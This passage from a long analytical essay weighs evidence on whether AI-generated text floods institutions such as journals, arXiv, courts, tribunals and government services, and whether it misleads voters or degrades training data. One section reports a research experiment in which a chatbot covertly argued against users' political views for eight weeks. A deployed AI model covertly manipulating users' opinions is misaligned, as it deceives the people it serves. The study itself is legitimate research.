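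Narayanan's strongest evidence is about hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye of Yale studied 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. But the link between how well a letter fitted the job and getting a callback weakened by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead. A careful letter used to show that the applicant had read the advertisement and wanted the job. Employers have lost some of that information, and applicants with little work history may find it harder to stand out. This can happen even if the number of applications stays the same.

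### Magazines and journals

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, write that it had received five times its usual number of submissions. Figures given at the time by the editor, Neil Clarke, suggest a smaller rise in the total but a steep rise in machine-written stories. He had rejected about 100 machine-written stories in January and about 500 in the first 20 days of February, when about 700 other stories arrived. The count depends on the editors' judgement of what was machine-written, but the timing leaves little doubt about the cause. Clarke compared the result to "a room of screaming toddlers" that drowned out the writers the magazine wanted to hear. The magazine reopened to submissions the following month.

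arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has the same problem on a much larger scale. On October 1, 2026, as Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year up to 2024 and by 40% a year after that. At the earlier rate, about 24,700 papers would have arrived in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than actually did. AI probably accounts for much of the excess, but not necessarily by producing slop. Researchers also use it to write code and analyse data, so some of the additional papers will report real work that they finished sooner. Some of the growth also comes from AI's popularity as a research subject. Prachee Avasthi (2026) notes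 that submissions in arXiv's category for AI research grew more than sixfold in two years, and a booming field would attract more papers even if people wrote every word.

Boboris reports that the September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. According to Gault (2026), arXiv says that many submissions don't meet its standards and that it is seeing more papers that are narrow in scope, split from a single study, or dense and AI-written. This is the impression of people who handle the papers rather than a count. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors take up much of the volunteer moderators' time, and that other people's papers could be delayed "for days or weeks as a result".

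Poor papers have also become harder to recognise. Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI tool to write up an experiment he had never performed, which took 54 seconds. Moderators used to judge a paper partly by how well it dealt with earlier research, but Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, says they often can't identify AI slop from the abstract or even by skimming the whole text. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" when the argument isn't quite there. An editor who could once reject such an article after a page may now have to read all of it.

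Rosenthal describes how Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues tried to separate the effect of AI from other growth in submissions to the management journal Organization Science. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Manuscripts with little or no AI text became less common, so all of the growth was in manuscripts with more AI text.

This is better evidence than a simple count, but authors who would have submitted anyway also started using AI. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 manuscripts, all human-written, and now receives 142, of which 60 are human-written. Perhaps 40 of the other 82 come from authors who would have submitted anyway. The remaining 42 could be there because AI makes writing easier, or because the field is growing and its members happen to use chatbots.

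Gartenberg and colleagues also found that manuscripts with more AI text were harder to read, with longer words and more jargon. Average readability barely changed between 2013 and ChatGPT's release, then fell sharply. If harder-to-read manuscripts take longer to review, the workload has grown by more than 42%.

Some reviewers have responded by letting AI do the reading. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference, as fully AI-generated, but only 9% of the papers as more than half AI text. Authors who spent months on a paper may therefore be judged by a reviewer who didn't read it.

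### Programmers' forums and bug reports

Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT on December 5, 2022, five days after the tool's release. The site's moderators said that users had posted thousands of them. The answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and only someone who knew the subject could tell. The count is rough, but the cause of the influx is clearer than in almost any other case because the tool was so new.

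Programmers taking their questions to chatbots eventually hurt Stack Overflow more than the flood of machine-written answers did. The number of new questions on the site fell steeply over the next few years. A site can lose users this way even if it keeps machine-written answers out.

curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had a problem with money. From 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026. He said that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. The team used to read six or seven reports for each real flaw, and now had to read more than 20.

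AI slop accounts for only part of that fall. In mid-2025 Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of reports were slop. If 100 reports contain 20 pieces of slop and five real flaws, removing the slop raises the share of real flaws from 5% to about 6%, still far below the old rate. The other bad reports may have come from people who were careless without AI, or who used it in ways Stenberg's team didn't recognise.

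curl has also benefited from AI. In 2025 a researcher who used AI tools to examine its code sent the project a list of problems that led to dozens of fixes. The sender had checked the results first, so the team did not have to sort real flaws from invented ones.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Courts are the best place to measure the flood, because their records are public and go back decades. They are also badly placed to limit it, because American federal courts can't simply refuse to hear cases the way a magazine can close to submissions for a month, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

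From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed.

Several details suggest AI played a part. The number of people suing without a lawyer roughly doubled, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. If lawyers had simply become less affordable, more defendants should have gone without them too. The growth was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task at the start is to write a clear account of what happened. There was hardly any growth in patent or securities cases, which take years of specialist work. All but six states had more self-represented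 cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a change in one region's rules can't explain the rise.

Shah and Levy also ran Pangram's detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from before the AI period, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the growth in cases. Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so there are no unaffected courts to use as a comparison.

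In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal cases and found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. The share had already reached 13.1% in the last year before ChatGPT, so part of the rise probably has another cause. Cohen-Sasson then looked for typical features of AI writing in complaints from two broad categories of case. After allowing for false positives, these features appeared in 13.9% of the complaints that self-represented people wrote without using a court's standard form.

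Flagged complaints are too few to account for all the growth. The average number of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, so about 35% of the later cases were additional. If the 13.9% applied to all the later cases, flagged complaints would explain at most two fifths of the growth, even if nobody would have filed them without AI. The rest must come from something else, or from AI help that leaves little trace in the wording. For instance, somebody might learn from a chatbot that they have a claim and then fill in the court's form by hand.

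The extra cases have created more work for courts. A court's docket lists every motion, response, order and hearing in a case. Shah and Levy found that by the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The increase came from both more cases and more entries per case, which rose from 17 to 23 on average. An entry can be a two-line notice or a long motion, so this is only a rough measure of work. The cases took no longer to resolve than before the pandemic, which suggests the courts had kept up so far.

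State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, under simpler rules and usually for lower fees, so Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there, but the evidence from state courts is much weaker. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil cases rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts said that court administrators did not know for certain whether AI was responsible. AI seems unlikely to explain the rise, which was about 11%, because Shah and Levy found AI text in only 1% of federal complaints from 2023. Many contract cases are debt-collection suits, which companies were filing in bulk long before ChatGPT.

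Detectors could help, but lawyers' prose is hard for them to classify. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that they can wrongly flag writing by people who learned English as a second language, a serious flaw when studying people without lawyers. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing machine-written text cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. That study didn't test Pangram, the detector Shah and Levy used. Their single false flag in 800 suggests that Pangram rarely mistook older human writing for AI, so errors in their figures are more likely to come from missed AI text than from wrongly flagged human writing.

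Researchers at Stanford found a way to test detectors on court documents that a model had certainly helped to write. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and some people cite them without checking. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide by April in which courts penalised people for such errors. About 800 were in the United States, and one lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700. The tally is a poor measure of how many people use AI, because it leaves out everyone who checked their citations, but it supplies documents whose origin is known.

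The Stanford team calibrated detectors on these documents and comparable ones, then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like the ones with invented citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that in Santa Clara County that share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. Before calibration, one detector had flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

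The one-third figure may still be an underestimate, because people who check a model's work may produce complaints that look less like the careless ones. Santa Clara is in Silicon Valley, where people probably took up AI early, so the share may be lower in other counties. The figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show that the court received more cases.

### Councils, tribunals and ministries

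Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar surges in 12 countries. From 2,288 public services, they kept 84 cases in which requests had become more numerous or more complex and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases.

Requests became longer or more complex in about 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with both happening in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in court cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long, which a limit on the number of letters would not prevent.

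Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in so many countries and services are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. This is only moderately convincing, because officials read the same news, and blaming AI is more comfortable than admitting to a staff shortage or a badly designed rule. Some of the surges also began before ChatGPT. But officials may have missed other cases, because a chatbot's prose is much easier to recognise than an online form that a chatbot helped to fill in. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of the growth AI caused, and they describe the strain so far as moderate compared with earlier surges, such as campaigns that sent officials huge numbers of identical comments.

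People who handle complaints in Britain have started to talk about an "AI clog". TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that public bodies were struggling with a sharp rise in the number and length of complaints, which many public servants blamed on chatbots. Some complaints rely on sources that are irrelevant or don't exist. These accounts are impressions and could exaggerate the change, because a caseworker will remember one 60-page complaint better than ten short ones.

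The figures are firmer for employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, reports that claims rose by 39% in the year to March 2026, and that tribunals were already listing hearings for 2029. A worker unfairly dismissed this year and their employer may both wait about three years for a decision. Freedman thinks AI clearly contributed to surges like this but may not be the only cause. A wave of redundancies or a change in employment law would also increase claims, and a backlog from earlier years makes any rise harder to absorb.

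Freedman argues that modern states ration their services by making them difficult to use, often deliberately, and that AI removes the difficulty. About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, or around 2 billion a year by his estimate. This figure reflects demand for help but doesn't measure the work created for officials, since someone who asks a chatbot when to renew a passport may be saving the passport office a phone call.

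### Letters from invented citizens

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested what happens when someone submits machine-written messages as the opinions of many citizens. He used GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His program submitted 1,001 comments to a federal website over four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the website received. People later asked to tell a sample of them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

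The experiment showed that one student, using a model far weaker than today's, could supply most of the comments on a public proposal. It did not show that the comments would change the outcome. Because a consultation is not a vote, a thousand comments that repeat a few arguments should carry little more weight than one. Generated comments may mainly give officials a reason to take all comments less seriously.

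In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell measured how politicians responded to machine-written e-mails. They sent more than 30,000 e-mails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3. The reply rate for the machine-written e-mails was lower by less than two percentage points. The replies show that most legislators' offices either did not notice the difference or did not act on it. A reply may be a standard letter from an assistant, though, so the replies aren't evidence that the e-mails influenced anyone's vote.

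Neither experiment shows how often people do this in practice. Most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected involve ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few are organised campaigns, such as mass requests for official documents or mass challenges to voters' registrations. But officials in Germany and Japan have already dismissed responses to public consultations in batches, which may save time at the risk of discarding honest comments.

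### People who used to give up

The effort of writing an application was never a good test of its merit. It discouraged people who didn't care much about their application, but also people with little schooling, poor English or no money for a lawyer or an editor, and some of the additional text comes from this second group.

In Cohen-Sasson's sample of federal cases, the complaints with signs of AI writing came more often from people who had not sued before, so they aren't just the work of a few habitual litigants writing faster. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them.

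Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others, although the flagged ones cited far more legal authorities. The flagged complaints did not win more often either. These figures don't show that AI harmed people's chances, because they cover only people who filed a complaint, and some AI users might not otherwise have filed one. But somebody who brings a hopeless case with a chatbot's encouragement may lose the $405 federal filing fee and spend months worrying. Cohen-Sasson also found that the growth did not closely match the low-income groups that advocates of access to justice worry about most.

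More applications for public services can mean that more people are asking for what the law already promises them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. Few people would call those reports spam, but they still created work. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many services have budgets based on the assumption that only some of the people entitled to them will apply. If a chatbot helps the others to claim, the resulting strain comes from a cost that the government had avoided because the forms were difficult.

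Researchers make a similar argument about arXiv's cap. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record each month depends on how much volunteers can read, not on how much science people do. Somebody with AI tools and laboratory automation can get from a question to a result in days, but the cap restricts them as much as somebody who posts slop, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi's own post is an example of AI-assisted text with a human author. She complained to Claude at length, had it organise the complaints into a draft, and revised the parts she disagreed with.

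Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, agrees that a website's inability to cope doesn't show that more publishing is bad, although he works at the research repository Figshare, which is under the same pressure. He asks why people shouldn't share an interesting theory they developed over a weekend with a chatbot, since people without chatbots also publish things that are wrong or unoriginal. But he recognises that somebody then has to check it. Chirag Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, observes that nearly all the incentives reward writing. For example, researchers can add the papers they post to their publication lists, but not the papers by other people that they read carefully.

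The quickest responses to a surge in submissions, such as fees or in-person appointments, tend to exclude the people who have only just gained access. In 14 of the 84 government cases, officials had already made applying harder in some way.

### Measuring hours and outcomes

Nearly all these figures are counts of documents, but the damage is in the time people spend reading them and the time other people spend waiting. An institution could measure reading time by timing its staff on a random sample of submissions each year. It could also record how long each person waits and report the figure separately for people who used no AI, since they are delayed without having benefited from it.

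A court or council could estimate how much of the growth in submissions AI causes by surveying a random sample of the people who write to it. The survey would ask them in confidence whether a chatbot helped them and whether they would have written without it. Some answers would be wrong, but the survey would count people who got advice from a chatbot and then wrote everything themselves, which no detector can do. Chatbot outages would provide a check. If online complaints fell by a fifth whenever the popular chatbots were down for a day, and the missing complaints did not arrive later, chatbots would probably be responsible for at least a fifth of complaints.

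Institutions would also need to know whether the additional submissions were any good. Suppose a tribunal used to decide 10,000 claims a year, of which 40% succeeded, and now decides 13,900, of which 35% succeed. The number of successful claims has risen from 4,000 to 4,865. If the original claimants do as well as before, the additional claims have a success rate of:

(4,865 − 4,000) / (13,900 − 10,000) = 865 / 3,900 = 22%

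In this example, 865 people would get a remedy they would otherwise not have had, and the tribunal would hear 3,035 more claims that fail. If almost none of the additional claims succeeded, most of the extra hearings would be wasted. If close to 40% succeeded, the new claims would be as sound as the old ones, and the solution would be to appoint more judges rather than reduce the number of claimants.

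## Whether it leaves people misinformed or distrustful

Nobody keeps a record of people's false beliefs, so researchers have looked for damage in web pages, in experiments on persuasion, and in elections. They have also asked whether people now doubt things that are true, which could happen even if AI-generated text persuades nobody of anything.

### Six complaints about the web

Dolezal and colleagues, who estimated that about 35% of new sites contained AI text by mid-2025, used the same monthly samples to test six common complaints about it. For each complaint, they chose a measure, calculated it for every month, and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. They expressed the result as a correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. They also asked American adults whether they agreed with each complaint.

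| Complaint | Measure | ρ | p-value | Americans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing is becoming artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Ideas and viewpoints are becoming less varied | Similarity of the pages' content | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |
| False information is more common | Share of factual claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
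| Articles link to fewer outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Articles are longer and say less | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if AI text had no connection with the measure. Only the first two complaints had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. As AI text spread, new pages became more cheerful and more alike in content, but their style, accuracy, links and density showed no clear change.

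With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The test would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time, so the 0.24 for style is inconclusive. The measure of style is also crude, because writers with quite different voices still use many of the same three-letter sequences.

The test for falsehood is weaker still. Fifty fact-checkers each checked up to five claims in each of five articles, or at most about 38 claims a month. Suppose 5% of the claims in human-written articles are false and 10% of those in machine-written ones. As the machine-written share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. But with 38 claims, chance alone would typically move a month's rate by more than three percentage points. The correlation between the machine-written share and the error rate would be about 0.13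 on average, far too weak to detect, even though machine-written articles had twice the error rate. The test would probably have caught a tenfold difference, so it is evidence against a collapse in accuracy but not against a moderate decline.

The two positive results have a different weakness. The amount of AI text rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose steadily would correlate with it. If the Internet Archive had gradually saved more pages from shops, for example, its samples would have become more cheerful and more alike even without AI text. Comparing month-to-month changes would guard against this.

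Sites with AI text were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and scored 107% higher for positive tone. But the similarity scores were only 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical, so two sites with AI text still typically have very little in common. The two groups may also differ in purpose as well as authorship, since a dog-walking business has reason to sound cheerful whoever writes its pages. Comparing human-written and machine-written pages about the same subject would separate the effect of authorship from that of purpose.

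The public is more pessimistic than these measurements justify, above all about style and falsehood. The survey figures for falsehood contain an error, because the shares who agreed (75.1%), were neutral (14.3%) and disagreed (20.6%) add up to 110%, while the figures for the other five complaints add up to 100%. If one of those three shares is ten points too high, at least 65% of people still agreed.

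They may be right about their own experience. The statement was about errors they personally encounter, and they also read chatbot answers, search summaries and social media posts, which the samples didn't cover. But attitudes to AI seem to influence the answers. Among people who took a side, 91% of those with an unfavourable view of AI's effect on society agreed with the complaints, compared with 71% of everyone else.

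### Arguments in conversation and in bulk

Even if the average page is as accurate as before, someone could use models to spread particular falsehoods. The harm would then depend on how persuasive machine-written arguments are, and in conversation they are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models, champion debaters and professional canvassers argue for British policies in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

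The models' main advantage was speed. A debater took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while a model wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

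The quantity of information persuaded people whether or not it was accurate, which seems to confirm the fear of a flood of AI-generated text. But participants received it all in a single conversation that they were paid to take part in. A thousand pages of propaganda could work the same way only on someone who reads many of them.

The effect also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

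A propagandist might sustain a fading effect by repeating the message, and a field experiment has tested something close to this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

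The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage a little, because that conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. The covert chatbot may also have had few chances to argue, since most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. The result doesn't show that people see through covert arguments. It does suggest that a persuasive chatbot has little effect when people are using it for something else. People usually come across bulk text in much the same way, while looking for a recipe or a product review.

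Single messages can work if people read them. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which short policy messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. But the participants had agreed to read the messages. For text that arrives unasked, a rough calculation is:

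average change in opinion = share who read it × change per reader × share of the change that lasts

If 2% of people read a message, it moves each of them by ten points, and 15% of that change lasts, the average lasting change across the whole population is 0.03 points. Better writing can increase only how far each reader moves. A larger volume of AI-generated text could increase the share of people who read such messages, but only if more text leads to more reading, and the evidence on exposure gives little reason to expect a large increase.

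Experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues suggest that, among the people AI-generated text does reach, true arguments are not reliably more persuasive than false ones, though later corrections undid the harm. After a model had argued against a conspiracy theory, people wrote much more accurate mock social media posts, whereas arguments in favour had little effect on what they wrote. If the same holds outside the laboratory, falsehoods from chatbots may spread less well from person to person than corrections do.

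### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the 2024 elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found no sign of the "train wreck" that Gary Marcus had feared. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Union elections combined. About 6% of the misleading election claims that the News Literacy Project collected in the United States involved AI. Plain lies and old pictures in a false context were far more common.

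These counts are better evidence about deepfakes than about text. A fact-checker can often recognise a synthetic video, but a false rumour that a chatbot drafted looks like any other rumour and would normally be counted as human work. Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there should have been a gap between the polls and the results. The absence of such a gap rules out a large effect, but polls often miss by two or three points, so an effect of half a point could decide a close race and go undetected.

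They also doubt that AI will degrade public debate, because most people rely on a few familiar news sources. But they allow that AI could matter more where there is little other information, such as in a local contest that no newspaper covers.

Models have improved greatly since 2024. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were therefore a harder test for the sceptics.

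*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the early evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence that the advertisements failed. Republicans might have done even worse without them, and if the advertisements changed minds early in the campaign, the polls would already have reflected that. The evidence also concerns advertisements, many of them presumably video, rather than masses of text.

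Text messages are more relevant. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using chatbots to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Two months before the vote, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Felix Simon accepted that models had become very persuasive but thought it would be harder to turn that into influence.

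### Covert operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda operation whose accounts the company had banned.

Some AI-assisted influence operations do reach a real audience. Russian operators ran a sham think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 for its impact, higher than any other it had disrupted. Tadepalli calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective, citing OpenAI's first report, in which none of five scored above 2 on a six-point scale. He doesn't mention the later Russian case.

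The Russian success owed little to mass-produced text, though. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents. Their internal reports may overstate their success, since they had reason to exaggerate to their superiors, but some of the campaign's claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

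*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets. The operators also used ChatGPT to write large numbers of social media comments, which Antoniuk reports drew little attention. Text placed in outlets that already had readers did better than text posted in bulk, but the number of articles doesn't show how many readers believed them.

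### The liar's dividend

A flood of AI-generated text can also help liars who don't use any of it. Once people know that fakes are easy to make, liars can benefit from dismissing true evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend.

Suppose voters think a minister is equally likely to be honest or corrupt, and then a leaked memo suggests that the minister took a bribe. If such a memo turns up for 40% of corrupt ministers, and forgers produce one against 2% of honest ministers, the memo makes corruption about 95% likely. If AI lets forgers target 20% of honest ministers, the same memo makes corruption only 67% likely. A corrupt minister then has some hope of dismissing a real memo as AI-generated. Voters' added doubt is reasonable in this example, because more of the memos are forgeries. If a newspaper checks the memos before publishing them and catches nine in ten forgeries, a published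 memo again makes corruption about 95% likely.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media. Written evidence therefore seems easier to deny than video, though realistic AI video may since have narrowed the difference.

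Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians have always denied inconvenient facts, and their supporters have often believed them. Investigators can still compare a document with other records and witness accounts. No systematic study has yet shown that blaming AI has changed the outcome of a major political controversy.

### Doubting everything or doubting strangers

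If people can't tell what is genuine, they might trust everything less and give up on the news. Or they might rely more on the few outlets they already know, as in the example of the newspaper that checks its memos. Some evidence points to the first response. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

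Campaigns that tell people to distrust machine-written text could also make them more cynical while leaving them almost as easy to mislead. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, on the influence of a misleading AI-generated article. Warning people beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the specific claims afterwards did reduce it, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it.

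The best evidence for the second response comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), in which Filipe Campante and colleagues studied readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The newspaper showed a randomly chosen group of readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. The researchers then tracked what these readers and a comparison group did on the newspaper's site.

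The demonstration increased readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, by 0.1. Yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5%. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1% higher than in the comparison group, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. Those figures imply that cancellations fell from roughly three subscribers in 100 to two.

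Readers can trust a newspaper slightly less than before and still value it more if their trust in the alternatives has fallen further. Surveys that measured only trust in the news would record the fall of 0.1 standard deviations and give the impression that readers were turning away, when they were visiting more often.

There is therefore better evidence that people respond by relying more on outlets they know, at least if they already have one they value. The experiment tracked what readers did for months, while most of the evidence for general distrust comes from answers people gave soon after seeing a single example. Simon and Altay also cite international surveys in which people often still turn to mainstream media despite trusting them little. But subscribers to a serious newspaper are unusual. Somebody who follows the news only through strangers' posts has no such outlet to return to,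 and may stop paying attention. The experiment also used pictures and took readers only a few minutes to complete, so it can't show what years of reading machine-written text would do.

Relying on known outlets protects people only while those outlets stay reliable. Existing publications ran articles under the names of the invented Iranian journalists, and Brown Brothers Media bought established titles. If readers stick to familiar names, those names become more valuable to anyone who wants to mislead readers or sell them slop.

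### A study that could decide it

To tell general distrust from greater selectivity, researchers need to measure belief in true and false stories separately, from both familiar and unfamiliar sources. General distrust would lower belief in all of them. If people had become more selective, belief in stories from unknown sites would fall while belief in true stories from familiar outlets held steady or rose. A study that measures only belief in false stories can't distinguish selective readers from distrustful ones, because both would reject those stories.

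The participants should include people who don't pay for news. Researchers could ask all participants to install a browser extension that hides, for a random half of them, most of the pages and posts that a detector flags as machine-written. After six months, the researchers would compare what the two groups believed, which outlets they visited, and whether they accepted a politician's claim that a genuine document was fake. With about 1,570 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the size of the fall in trust in the German experiment.

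Hiding the text would not make people forget that fakes exist, and knowing this may create more distrust than the text itself does. The researchers could also show a random half of each group the demonstration that Süddeutsche Zeitung used. If the demonstration lowered trust equally in both groups and hiding machine-written text made no difference, the distrust would come mostly from hearing about machine-written text, and removing it would do little to restore trust.

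## Whether it spoils the data for later models

Language models learn largely from web pages, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of those pages now contain text that earlier models wrote or edited. Some researchers fear that each generation of models will therefore learn from a narrower and less accurate record of human writing than the one before, until the models become useless. They call this model collapse. If they are right, AI-generated text on the web will also harm people who rely on chatbots, even if they never visit a content farm.

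### How rare things disappear

A model learns from a sample of text, and a sample can miss rare things. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Somebody rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens in about 16% of attempts. A second die made to match those ten rolls will have no 2, and neither will any die copied from it.

Text can lose rare subjects in the same way. Suppose a few hundred web pages describe a local wedding custom. Models usually favour likely continuations, so a model that writes a million pages about weddings will mention the custom less often than people did. A second model trained on those pages learns even less about it, and a third may never encounter it. Common details, such as white dresses and tiered cakes, take up a growing share of the text.

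A bell curve shows how quickly variety can shrink. Draw *n* random numbers from the curve and fit a new curve to them by calculating their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Then draw *n* numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the new curve tends to be slightly too narrow. After *k* rounds:

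expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

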